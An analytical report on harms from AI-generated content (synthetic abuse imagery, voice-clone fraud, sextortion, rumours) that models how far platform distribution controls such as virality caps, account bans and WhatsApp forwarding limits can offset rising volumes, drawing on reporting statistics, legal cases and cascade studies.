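| Some link to AI, with too little detail to tell what | over 133,000 |

In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-linked reports from all companies. Newspapers and a Senate press release presented the total as a surge in synthetic material, but Amazon had scanned its AI training data and reported files that matched a database of known abuse images. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the misunderstanding to the reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" checkbox for anything from a synthetic image to an old photograph in a training set. Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images, and that it had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, so many of the files may not have been CSAM.

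Even the remaining 400,000 or so reports are tips and don't correspond to separate victims or images, as EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) points out. The number of files that NCMEC staff classed as AI-generated is a better guide to the amount of material. They classed more than 158,000 images and videos this way between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000 as AI-generated.

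Both organisations mostly count material that has left its maker's computer or was made on a service whose operator was monitoring it. Material that someone makes at home with an open-weight model and never shares appears in neither count unless the police find it some other way. So the statistics are weakest for the harm that doesn't depend on an audience. Nobody knows how much of this unshared material exists, and a fall in the amount analysts find online wouldn't show that people were making less.

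### Making, possessing and sharing in law

Legislators face a version of the distinction between f and kx when they decide whether criminal law should punish someone who makes an image but never shows it to anyone.

UK law punishes creating and possessing CSAM as well as distributing it, whether or not AI was involved. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers making and distributing, and section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 covers simple possession. Courts interpret "making" to include downloading a copy. Both statutes apply to synthetic images that look like photographs. The Independent (2025) reported that every AI video the IWF had confirmed so far that year was realistic enough for the law to treat it as genuine footage. Drawings, cartoons and obvious computer graphics fall under a separate offence in section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009.

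The UK has since made it illegal to adapt or distribute an AI model designed to generate abuse material, as *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* reports. This generation control applies even if the model hasn't yet produced anything. Under a strict ban on making images, a developer who tests whether a model will produce CSAM commits an offence if it does. In November 2025 the government proposed a legal defence for developers and approved testers, so that they could check models before release.

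American law depends much more on whether the child is real. Federal law treats a picture altered to show an identifiable minor in a sexual act as child pornography, and makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess one. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography as unconstitutional, reasoning that such images record no crime and that nobody is abused to make them. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against *obscene* images of minors, which applies even if the minor doesn't exist.

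A federal district court in Wisconsin applied that law to AI images in February 2025, in *United States v. Anderegg*. Prosecutors charged a man with producing, distributing and possessing obscene synthetic images of minors, and with sending obscene material to a child. The judge let the production and distribution charges stand but dismissed the possession charge, relying on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected the possession of obscene material at home. Under the judge's reasoning, someone who generates and keeps such images at home can be tried for producing them but not for possessing them. The prosecutors appealed.

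The premise of *Ashcroft* is also weaker than it was in 2002. The Court could assume that an artist or a computer graphics program could make an image without any child being abused. But some image generators were trained on data that included photographs of real abuse. Kamachee and colleagues note that researchers found CSAM in the dataset used to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. It is far from obvious that this gives a court enough reason to treat every image such a model makes as having a victim, since the connection between any one output and any one child is very weak.

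For sexual images of adults, the two countries differ in a similar way. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, a synthetic intimate image without the subject's consent, but not to make one and keep it. Some American states do punish creation, but Ding and colleagues found that several of these laws don't define clearly or consistently whether the "creator" is the user, the company that runs the app or the developer of the model. In the UK, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said in January 2026 that she had accelerated a ban on creating such images.

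### Output aimed at one person

A phone call in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to beg a grandmother for bail money only has to reach her to do harm. A virality circuit breaker, which slows the spread of rapidly shared content, can't stop this scam because nobody forwards the call.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the first official American figures on AI in fraud. Complainants reported 22,364 AI-related crimes in 2025, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total. Older adults, roughly those aged 60 and over, account for a large share of these losses, $352 million according to AARP, an organisation for older people. AARP lists cloned voices in "family in distress" calls among the methods.

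In these statistics, the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) treats "AI related" as a label for the tool a criminal used, and the label is available only after somebody has selected a crime type. A victim who never realised that a voice was synthetic has no reason to mention AI. The FBI said the totals could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But a complaint can also involve AI when the scam would have worked without it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with $3.5 billion in losses, and these include scams that needed no cloned voice.

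In the FBI's data, the average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The mix of crimes could explain the whole difference, because $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, in which the average loss is about $118,500 with or without AI. The higher average is therefore not good evidence that AI makes fraud more lucrative.

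Investment scams also show that fraud can depend somewhat on audience size. The FBI describes how scammers find targets through text messages, social media, advertisements and dating apps, then move the conversation to a messaging service, where they manipulate each victim. An advertisement with a fake celebrity endorsement might reach 100,000 people and draw in ten. If a platform halved the ad's reach, it would probably protect about five of them. Once the private conversation has started, though, limits on circulation no longer protect the victim.

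The exception to the formula applies here. An email filter or a blocked phone number can stop a message before it reaches its only target, and so prevent the whole of f. But such measures have to succeed against each message separately, whereas slowing a viral post early prevents all the later shares that would have followed from it.

Sextortion, in which somebody threatens to publish a sexual image unless the victim pays or sends more images, depends on the image not having circulated, because a blackmailer who has published it can no longer threaten to. Until recently, the blackmailer first had to get a real image. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send one, and the offender made an explicit AI image of the child and used that instead.

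No official count separates these cases from ordinary sextortion. The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion submissions of all kinds in 2025. Complainants under 20 filed 11,316 of them and lost about $1.3 million, or roughly $115 each. Money is a very poor measure of the harm, since NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who took their own lives after financial sextortion. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025, up 37% on the year before. In Britain, under-18s had already made more sextortion reports by October 2026 than in the whole of 2025, and 95% of them involved boys, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*.

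Platforms might still weaken the threat. NCMEC's Take It Down service computes a digital fingerprint of an image, which participating platforms can use to detect and remove copies. In 2025 people used it to seek the removal of more than 273,000 images and videos. If victims were confident that nobody could post the picture anywhere, they would have much less reason to pay, so a distribution control could reduce harm that occurs before any distribution. But a frightened 15-year-old would have to know the service exists and believe it works, and the blackmailer could still send the image straight to the child's parents through a platform that doesn't participate.

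### Intimate images of someone the maker knows

Making a convincing fake of a private person used to require skill or a large collection of photographs. Kamachee and colleagues describe a technique from September 2022 that lets a user teach an image generator a particular person's appearance from three to five pictures. A few social media posts or a school yearbook can supply them. Newer "nudify" apps need only one photograph and a few minutes.

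NCMEC reports that the makers are often the victim's classmates, and that the pictures can end up circulating around a school. Suppose a pupil posts one to a group chat with 30 members. By lunchtime, everyone the victim sees each day may have looked at it, without anyone forwarding it. A platform that watches for fast-growing posts would never detect one with so few views, yet a further 10,000 views from strangers in other countries might hurt the victim less than the first 30 did. In the formula, k starts high and then falls, so distribution controls that act on large audiences cut the views that harm the victim least.

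It is less clear how much harm an intimate image does if nobody posts it. Ding and colleagues count creating such an image without consent, or threatening to, as abuse in itself. They cite research on a chilling effect, in which female victims withdraw from online spaces because they fear harassment. A victim can have that fear, and act on it, without knowing whether another image exists.

There is little direct evidence about unposted images. The closest evidence comes from Report Remove, a British service through which under-18s can report sexual images of themselves that somebody has shared *or might share*. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), 420 reports in the first half of 2026 included images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that 268 of those 420 reports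 included images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The IWF's chief executive argues that the mere existence of such an image leaves a child open to extortion and intimidation. The NSPCC, a child protection charity, adds that children who call its helpline about faked images are often frightened and ashamed.

These figures show that some children seek help over images they believe to be fake. They don't separate children whose pictures were already online from those who only feared they would be, so they can't show how much of the distress would remain without circulation. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* also cautions that AI may not have made every image, because the category includes other kinds of editing. Surveying victims about images that nobody had posted would be much more informative.

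A victim who never finds out about the image suffers no distress from it, and people disagree about whether it harms the victim or merely wrongs them. On either view, even a secret image carries some risk because it can leak later.

### Output that people use instead of sharing

People who ask a model for malicious software or help with a weapon want to run the software or build the weapon, and the harm comes from that use. They have no reason to post the result on Facebook and good reasons not to.

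For this class, x is zero from the start, so distribution controls have nothing to act on. Rescorla judges that AI models are already very effective at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that attackers currently have the advantage. Figures on the resulting harm are poor. The FBI counted 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with $32 million in losses, but that sum mostly leaves out lost business, wages and repair costs, and the totals don't show how many attackers had help from a model. For weapons there is no useful count, because the worry is about rare events that would be very bad even if they happened only once.

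Defenders can act after generation by patching software, keeping backups and restricting the sale of dangerous materials. These measures may well be better than anything a model's developer can do, but they aren't distribution controls, and platforms don't operate them.

Wider circulation matters a little if somebody publishes the code or instructions for an attack, because each capable reader becomes another possible attacker. Taking the post down therefore does some good. But the risk comes from the few readers who have both the skill and the motive, so reaching ten of them is worse than reaching a million other people.

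### Floods

A large number of outputs can do harm even if only one person sees each of them. A hotline, court or newsroom has to look at what people send it, so a thousand worthless submissions can crowd out one that matters.

Suppose a hotline can review C reports a day and receives N, of which U are urgent. If N is larger than C and the staff can't tell which reports are urgent without opening them, they will miss about

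U(1 − C/N)

urgent reports each day. With capacity for 1,000 reports and 1,000 arriving, they miss none. If another 1,000 useless reports arrive, they miss half of the urgent ones, although the number of children in danger hasn't changed.

Amazon's reports to NCMEC show how quickly this can happen, even though a model didn't write them. Pfefferkorn calculates that the company's AI division went from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. The reports arrived without the files or any context. NCMEC uses companies' notifications, internal alerts and manual review to pick out urgent cases, and escalated more than 53,000 of them in 2025. It doesn't open reports at random, so the formula overstates what it misses. But sorting reports well requires good information, and more than 10% of the reports from technology companies in 2025 lacked enough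 detail to determine where the offence took place.

Synthetic images make the sorting harder in another way. NCMEC's systems automatically recognise images that analysts have already labelled, so staff can concentrate on new material, where a child may be suffering abuse now. A freshly generated image is always new material, so someone has to check whether the child is real.

Limits on spread don't protect a hotline from bad reports, because the sender wants to reach only the hotline and reports are supposed to get through. The hotline can filter incoming reports or ask senders for better ones, as NCMEC did. By early 2026, Amazon's reports had improved significantly. Asking works with a company that has a reputation to protect, but presumably less well with someone who is flooding the hotline on purpose.

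### Rumours

The harm from a false rumour about an election or a bank depends almost entirely on how widely it circulates. The fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly would have done essentially no harm to the election if nobody had watched it. Each voter who believes such a clip and stays at home is harmed by losing a vote, but the result changes only if enough voters do the same. Extra views add little to the political damage below that threshold, but may add a great deal near it. A platform can therefore prevent most of the harm without deleting every copy, provided it keeps the audience small enough to stay well below the threshold.

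When f is near zero, there is no ceiling on what distribution controls can achieve. The strong claim could be true of rumours even if unrestricted models produced a hundred times as many, provided that platforms could cut each one's audience by a factor of a hundred.

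## How far can limits on spread offset growth in volume?

As the number of rumours grows, platforms would need to shrink the audience of each one to compensate. Whether they can shrink it enough depends on how people come to see a rumour, and a simple model of sharing gives a rough idea of the limits.

### A model of sharing

Suppose people post N harmful items, and each item starts with s viewers, who find it in a feed, a group chat or a list of recommendations. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new viewers each viewer brings in by resharing the item. If one viewer in 100 reshares it and each reshare reaches 80 new viewers, R is 0.8.

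The s starting viewers bring sR more, who bring another sR², and so on. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the views of one item add up to

s + sR + sR² + … = s/(1 − R).

Expected exposure from all N items is therefore

E = N·s/(1 − R).

If 1,000 items each start with 100 viewers and R is 0.8, total exposure is 1,000 × 100/(1 − 0.8), or 500,000 views. Of these, 100,000 are starting views and the other 400,000, or 80%, come from resharing. In this model, the fraction of views from resharing always equals R, so controls on resharing can cut exposure by at most that fraction.

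If the platform halves R to 0.4, exposure drops to about 167,000, but a threefold rise in N cancels that reduction. Blocking all resharing leaves 100,000 views. If N then grows tenfold, exposure reaches a million, twice what it was before the platform intervened.

The *break-even volume* of a distribution control is the factor by which the number of harmful items can grow before it cancels the gain from the control. For a control that cuts exposure by a share r, it is

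1/(1 − r).

Offsetting a doubling in volume takes a 50% cut in spread per item, a fivefold rise takes an 80% cut, and a hundredfold rise takes a 99% cut. The effect of resharing controls depends heavily on how much people reshared to begin with.

| R before the control | Break-even volume if R halves | Break-even volume if all resharing stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
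| 0.8 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 10.5 | 20 |

Limits on resharing therefore reduce exposure very little for items that people seldom reshare, and a great deal for items with an R close to 1. Cutting the starting audience, s, has a more predictable effect, because halving it halves exposure whatever R is. A platform can also do both, and the increases in volume that the two cuts can offset then multiply. Halving s and halving R from 0.8 to 0.4 would together offset a sixfold rise in volume.

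All this applies to harms that come entirely from the audience. If an item does some harm unseen, the same cut offsets less growth. With f and kx as before, the harm stays level only while the number of items grows by no more than

(f + kx)/(f + (1 − r)kx).

An 80% cut in exposure offsets a fivefold increase in volume if all the harm comes from people seeing the items, but only about a 1.7-fold increase if half the harm would occur even if nobody saw them.

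### How much do people reshare?

R is low for most online content. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2015), Goel, Anderson and colleagues traced about a billion Twitter *cascades* (chains of reshares that each start from one post) from July 2011 to June 2012. They tracked links to popular news, video, image and petition sites, and attributed each post to the most recent earlier post of the same link by someone the poster followed.

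The average cascade contained 1.3 posts, so ten original posts led to about three more. About 99% of all posts were either originals or one step away from an original. Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts.

If originals and reshares reach equally large audiences, these figures imply an R of 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. On that assumption, blocking all resharing of this material on Twitter would have cut exposure by only about 23%, and a 30% rise in volume would have cancelled that reduction. The average already includes the rare posts that spread widely.

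But audiences aren't equally large. Goel and Anderson's team found that an item's popularity depends mostly on the size of its largest single broadcast. They scored each cascade by the average distance between its posters, where a score of 2 means that everyone copied one account. Even among images and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median score was below 3. Limits on resharing miss most of the views when the original poster has the huge following, but they could prevent far more than 23% of views when a resharer has it, as with the verified accounts that spread the Pentagon hoax.

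Other data show the same pattern. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, by Goel, Watts and Goldstein, compared seven very different cases, including Twitter news stories, a Facebook app and a paid phone service, and found that most cascades were small in each. *This Post Won’t Go Viral*, a summary of the work on Messy Matters, reports that between 70% and 95% of cascades consisted of one person who persuaded nobody, and only 1% to 4% went beyond a single step. *How did Ebola information spread on twitter* covers 192,209 cascades with 12.4 million retweets. Of those retweets, 91% came directly from the original poster and 9% came from other retweets, so each retweet led to only about 0.09 more on average.

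These figures depend on inferring who got an item from whom, because platforms such as X credit every reshare to the original poster, as *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) explains. The inference becomes more error-prone as cascades grow. Goel and Anderson's team checked theirs against tweets that named a source and estimated its accuracy at about 95%, but figures like the 91% deserve some suspicion for large cascades in general.

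Falsehoods seem to spread better than the average link. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) cites the standard reference, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), for the finding that false news travels faster and deeper than true news. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports the same pattern in a large set of Twitter rumours. False rumours had larger cascades, which lasted about 150 hours on average, compared with 72 hours for true ones.

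Juul and Ugander's *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) compared true and false cascades of the same size to test whether false news also spreads in a different way. The results are consistent with very similar mechanisms that differ mainly in how infectious the item is. In the formula, this means false news has a higher R. MindBlog's *Online spread of false information depends on cascade size* (2021) concludes that lowering average infectiousness may be enough to limit false news. This favors distribution controls, because a given reduction in R achieves more when R is higher.

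A few items have an R above 1, at least at first. The formula then breaks down because each round is larger than the last and the sum has no limit. Lecture slides for a Stanford course (Leskovec, 2018) give reproduction numbers between 1 and 190 for the 1,000 most popular photo cascades in one dataset. Those photos are an extreme selection, and the estimates are based on how many of the first poster's own contacts reshared, so they may not hold beyond those contacts. *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades* (Liang, 2021) models how people's influence on one another weakens as a message gets further from its source. So R starts high and then falls, and an item can grow quickly for a while without reaching everyone. Pushing R below 1 early could prevent nearly all of such an item's later views.

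The fake Connolly bulletin had roughly 30,000 views and 200 shares. How much of that exposure a complete block on sharing would have prevented depends on how many viewers each share brought. If each brought 30, about 6,000 views came from sharing, R was 0.2, and the block would have prevented a fifth of the exposure. If each brought 120, R was 0.8 and the block would have prevented four fifths. Meta could presumably work out which estimate is closer, but the public figures are not enough to tell.

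### Many small items

The break-even volume rests on the assumption that the new items are like the old ones. That is risky for any control that acts only on popular items, such as a virality circuit breaker.

Suppose a platform stops showing an item once it has 10,000 views. If 100 harmful items would each have reached 50,000 views, the cap cuts exposure from five million views to one million, or by 80%. The number of such items could then grow fivefold before exposure returned to five million. If the same five million views were instead spread over 100,000 items with 50 views each, no item would reach the cap, so it would prevent no exposure and could not offset any growth in volume.

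Cheap generation makes the second situation easier to create. Someone who used to make one clip for everyone could make a thousand versions, each for a different town or hobby group. A trigger set at 100 posts would have acted on only one in 4,000 of the cascades that Goel and Anderson's team traced. Goel, Watts and Goldstein also found that most sharing takes place in small cascades, so a popularity trigger would miss most of it.

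The cap looks much more effective against an operator who relies on an occasional hit. Suppose the operator posts 1,000 clips, one gets two million views, and the other 999 get 50 each. The cap cuts total exposure from about 2.05 million views to about 60,000, and the operator would need roughly 34 times as many clips to restore the original total. A cap can therefore greatly reduce harmful exposure on a feed where a few posts win huge audiences, as long as the harmful exposure comes from those posts.

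A platform could also limit views per claim or topic instead of per item. A thousand clips announcing that the same candidate has withdrawn would then share one limit. This works only if the platform recognises that the clips make the same claim, which is harder when every version has different words and pictures. The limit would also slow the spread of honest posts on the subject.

### Starting audiences and resharing

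Forwarding limits and friction prompts act on R, as does anything else that makes sharing more work. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) examines 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook and finds that those requiring more effort from each participant spread more slowly. But high effort doesn't always prevent a large cascade. The Ice Bucket Challenge required people to make and post a video of themselves, far more work than tapping a button, and it still became one of the largest. Participants nominated specific friends to go next, and those friends faced social pressure to accept.

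Limiting reshares may also reduce views by a somewhat smaller percentage than it reduces reshares, because people's audiences overlap. Truong, Lou and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, simulated a social network and found that views of bad actors' messages rose with the number of reshares to the power of 0.8. A message with half as many reshares as another would therefore have about 43% fewer views. This compares different messages in a simulation, so it is only a rough guide to what would happen if a platform limited reshares.

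Other controls act on the starting audience. Banning an account cuts it off from its followers, and a posting limit caps how many items each account can post. Posting limits are unusual because, once accounts reach the limit, generating more items can't offset them as long as the operator can't get more accounts. For example, 1,000 accounts limited to ten posts a day can post at most 10,000 items a day between them, whether the operator's model generates 10,000 items or ten million.

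This makes accounts the main thing that anyone trying to spread harmful outputs needs to acquire. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms require accounts that post at very high rates to prove that a human runs them, and that platforms try harder to find and remove deceptive accounts. Both measures would become more important if AI agents could build their own followings, as Schroeder and colleagues expect, because that would raise s along with N.

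Ranking affects both numbers, because the platform decides who sees a new post and who sees a reshare. In *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*, Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 users under different ranking rules, with false items always making up 10% of the initial content. An average of 48% of users had recently engaged with a false item when the simulated platform recommended whatever was popular, compared with 27% when it recommended items similar to ones a user had already liked.

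However, the number of false items recommended to each user fell only from 13.6 to 10.6, a 22% cut, which gives a break-even volume of about 1.3. The researchers chose many of the settings by judgement and assumed that false news starts out more engaging than real news, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Still, fairly modest growth in supply could cancel out a change of ranking rule that looks dramatic when measured by how many users engage with falsehoods.

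### Does more supply get more attention?

The break-even volumes so far assume that ten times as many items get ten times as many starting views. Simon, Altay and Mercier would object that people have limited attention and limited demand for falsehoods, so most of the new items would go unseen. If so, the break-even volumes understate how much growth distribution controls can offset.

Limited attention alone doesn't help much. Suppose harmful items make up a share p of everything people see. If the number of harmful items grows by a factor V, nothing else changes, and every item keeps the same chance of being seen, the new share is

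Vp/(1 − p + Vp).

If p, the harmful share of a feed, is 1%, a tenfold rise in the volume of harmful items brings it to about 9%, so exposure grows about ninefold. Feeds are full, but the new items mostly displace harmless ones. Limited space only starts to matter when harmful items already fill much of the feed. With p at 20%, the same tenfold rise multiplies exposure by about 3.6. Simon, Altay and Mercier's own finding that the average user sees very little misinformation therefore means that full feeds offer that user hardly any protection. They offer more protection to the small group who already see a lot of misinformation. If AI also multiplies harmless content, p might not rise at all.

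Limited demand is more important. Suppose new falsehoods mostly compete with old ones, so that the average starting audience shrinks as N grows, in proportion to 1/N^a. If a is zero, every new item finds a full audience. If a is 1, new items only divide up the existing one. The break-even volume then becomes

(1/(1 − r))^(1/(1 − a)).

If a is 0.5, an 80% cut in spread offsets a 25-fold rise in volume instead of a fivefold one. The result therefore depends heavily on a, but there seems to be no good measurement of it for harmful AI content. It is probably higher for partisan rumours than for a fake news bulletin on the eve of an election.

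A simulation by Truong and colleagues gives some idea of what flooding can do when attention is limited. They used a network of about 10,000 Twitter accounts, limited each feed to the 15 most recent messages, and added about 500 bad accounts that posted worthless content. In one test, each ordinary account had a 1% chance of following each bad one, so a typical user followed about five bad accounts and 180 genuine ones. When the researchers gave the bad accounts' messages 32 times the exposure of ordinary ones, the average quality of what users saw fell to less than 70% of its normal level. Bad messages count as zero quality, so they must have filled roughly 30% of feeds or more, which is a large share but far from all of what users saw.

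Bad accounts did more damage by gaining followers than by flooding. When each user had a 10% chance of following each bad account, average quality fell by more than half without any flooding. At that rate, a typical user in the network follows about 50 bad accounts, more than a fifth of all the accounts they follow, although Truong and colleagues describe this as winning over a small fraction of the community.

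Data from X also suggest that reposting something repeatedly does little to make up for having few followers. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano et al., 2026) examined 4.43 billion reposts, made between April 2025 and March 2026, of posts that X classed as Japanese. The researchers looked for users who repost something, undo the repost and repost it, which puts the same post back into their followers' timelines. Nearly 900,000 posts had at least one user who reposted them three or more times. A post's later growth depended less on the number of repeats than on the estimated reach of the accounts repeating it. The researchers think the practice mostly reaches an existing audience again at different times, and they found no evidence that it takes reach away from other posts.

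This fits the view that posting more can't increase the audience. But posting a thousand different items differs from repeating one, because a follower who ignored a clip yesterday may well watch a new one today. The data also include only cascades with at least 1,000 reactions, so they leave out the small items that a popularity cap would miss.

Limited demand creates a problem for platforms too. If people who want falsehoods already have more than they can read, removing some falsehoods frees up attention for the rest. *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of Truong's model fitted to about 820,000 Italian posts and reshares about COVID-19 vaccines. In the real data, the five worst spreaders accounted for about 65% of reshares of low-quality content on the day after a chosen date, and about 40% four months later.

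The researchers then tested banning the five accounts they had selected with their best ranking method in each simulated network. When they deleted those accounts' later activity from a finished run, the daily share of low-quality content fell by 7.5 percentage points. When they banned the accounts during the run, it fell by only 5.9 points because the remaining users reshared other low-quality material instead. This reduced the expected benefit by about 21%, or about 12% with another ranking method. Leaving out this reaction makes the estimates of r and the break-even volume too high. The simulated operators also couldn't open new accounts, as real ones presumably would.

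Few models from 2025 and 2026 vary the supply of AI content, although that is the quantity most in dispute. Jakobsen and colleagues fix false items at 10% of the initial supply, and Liu and colleagues fix them at 10% of posts while comparing kinds of fact-checking. Liu and colleagues use language models to simulate users, and in their simulation false news didn't spread faster than real news. This conflicts with the evidence from real people and suggests that users simulated this way don't represent real demand well.

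*Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (Malhotra, 2026) varies the supply of misinformation, but only through a temporary surge. Each simulated person divides a fixed amount of attention between credible information and misinformation, and credible information becomes harder to process as general trust falls. During the surge, trust fell and people shifted their attention towards misinformation, which lowered trust further. The simulated society moved towards a state of low trust that tended to sustain itself. If real societies behave like this, harm would stay higher after a surge even if exposure returned to its old level, and the break-even volume would be an overestimate. The model illustrates a possible mechanism and isn't an estimate for any real platform.

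The harm from each view may also depend on the subject. The experiments in *'Flooding' using disinformation* produced somewhat different effects for genetically modified food than for sunscreen. The researchers speculate that flooding works better on topics people already argue about, because it is easier to make an existing debate look worse than to invent one. If so, platforms would need to cut exposure most on contested political subjects, where Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about limited demand is also strongest.

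## Do forwarding limits in messaging apps contain spread?

WhatsApp has lowered its forwarding limit several times since 2018. The app has more than two billion users, so this is a very large trial of a control that works by reducing R. WhatsApp had few alternatives because it encrypts messages end to end. It can't read them to find false ones and demote or delete them, as Facebook can, so it can only make all messages harder to pass on.

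### From 256 chats to one

In the spring and summer of 2018, rumours about child abductors circulated on WhatsApp in India, and mobs attacked people they took for kidnappers. Poynter (2018) put the deaths since May at roughly a dozen. On July 19 the Indian government warned WhatsApp that it might sue, according to Fortune (2018), and the company announced its first forwarding limit the same day in *More changes to forwarding* (2018). It has since tightened the rules in steps.

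| When | How many chats a user could forward a message to at once |
|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | 256 |
| July 2018 | 20, or five in India |
| January 2019 | Five everywhere |
| April 2020 | One, if the message had already passed through a chain of five or more chats |
| 2022, in test versions | One group, if the message had already arrived as a forward |

The last row comes from WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits*. WABetaInfo was describing test versions of the app and expected a wider release. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) describes a limit of five groups for an ordinary message and one group for a message that people have already forwarded several times.

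The app can apply these rules without reading the messages. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that each message carries a hidden counter that goes up by one whenever somebody forwards it. The counter doesn't record who sent or created the message. When it reaches five, the app labels the message "forwarded many times" and applies the strictest limit.

The rules limit how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. MIT Technology Review notes that people can still forward a message to many others one by one, which just takes longer. A chat can also be a group. Groups held up to 256 people in 2019, so one forward under the five-chat rule could reach 1,280 people, compared with about 65,000 under the old rule.

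Group size is also why even a limit of one chat can't guarantee that R stays below 1. The median group in Liu, Rahimian and Garimella's data had 104 members. Suppose a message reaches a group that size, and two members each forward it to another 104-member group, with no members in common among the groups. The 104 original viewers have then brought in 208 new ones, so R is 2 even though both people obeyed the limit.

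### What the company measured

In April 2020 WhatsApp reported that its earlier limits had reduced total forwards by 25% worldwide. Digital Trends' *WhatsApp effort to disrupt the spread of misinformation bears fruit* quotes a WhatsApp statement from later that month that the new one-chat limit had reduced "highly forwarded" messages by 70%. If exposure to harmful items fell by the same percentages, the break-even volumes would be about 1.3 for the earlier limits and 3.3 for the one-chat limit.

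That condition is very uncertain because the company counted messages, not views. A forward to a group of 200 people counts as one message, just like a forward to one friend.

The figures also don't distinguish false messages from true ones. WhatsApp pointed out that people forward jokes, prayers and useful information. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,391 messages labelled "forwarded many times", collected from volunteers' private groups. Misinformation made up more than 25% of them in India, 30% in Indonesia and 10% in Colombia. The samples were small and unrepresentative (the Indian one came from 31 Hindu men in one village), but they suggest that most of what the one-chat limit slows isn't false. They also date from 2023 and 2024, and without a similar count from before April 2020, there is no way to tell whether false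 messages fell by more or less than 70%.

The timing may also make the one-chat limit look more effective than it was. WhatsApp introduced it after a "significant increase" in forwarding during the first weeks of the pandemic, and announced the 70% fall before the month was over. Some of that fall may have come from the surge easing. Since the company changed the rule for everyone at once, there was no comparison group. The 2018 test could have provided one, because India had a lower limit than other countries, but WhatsApp reported only that the limit had "significantly reduced" forwarding around the world.

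The figures also don't cover other ways to share the same content. People who can't forward a video to five groups might post it as a new message or send a link to the same video on another site, and neither would count as a highly forwarded message.

### A simulation of three limits

The most detailed independent test of the limits is a simulation in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019). The researchers joined public political groups in three countries through invitation links and collected messages from 60 days before a national election to 15 days after it. They tracked images, which usually circulate unaltered, and matched copies by digital fingerprint.

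| Country | Groups | Users | Different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 414 | 17,465 | 258,000 |
| India | 5,839 | 362,739 | 509,000 |
| Indonesia | 217 | 8,388 | 16,000 |

Nearly 80% of the about 784,000 images appeared only once. Among the images that appeared in at least two groups, 80% lasted no more than two days, but a few were still circulating after two months.

The team then built a network for each country by linking any two groups with a member in common, and simulated how a piece of misinformation would move through it. They borrowed a model from epidemiology in which each user is in one of three states:

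- Susceptible users haven't seen the message.
- Exposed users have received it through one of their groups but haven't shared it.
- Infected users have shared it.

The simulation starts with one infected user, chosen at random, and has three parameters. Virality (α) is the probability that an exposed user shares the message. Exposition (β) is the rate at which exposed users become infected. As defined, α and β are hard to tell apart. The forward limit (φ) is the largest number of groups to which an infected user can send the message. Melo and colleagues set φ to 5, 20 and 256, and varied α from 0.001 to 1.

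Under all three limits, the message could reach everyone in the network within about 60 rounds. Lower limits slowed it but didn't stop it, and the paper is inconsistent about the size of the slowdown. The results section gives a reduction in speed of about ten times for any value of α, while the conclusion gives a delay of "up to two orders of magnitude" compared with the original limit of 256. The fairest reading is probably a slowdown of ten to a hundred times, and ten is the safer figure.

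The finding that limits only delay spread follows partly from the model's assumptions. In the basic version, users never lose interest and, once exposed, keep getting chances to share the message, so everyone in a connected network eventually sees and shares it, even when α is 0.001. In the formula from the previous section, by contrast, each viewer gets only one chance to reshare, so a limit that pushes R below 1 makes the message die out.

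Melo and colleagues partly addressed this in a second version, in which a message stops spreading after a fixed number of rounds. With a limit of five groups and both α and β at 0.1, a message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds reached nearly all of them. But they reported this version only for the limit of five, so the paper doesn't establish how much a lower limit reduces the final audience of a message that people get bored with, a figure needed to calculate the break-even volume.

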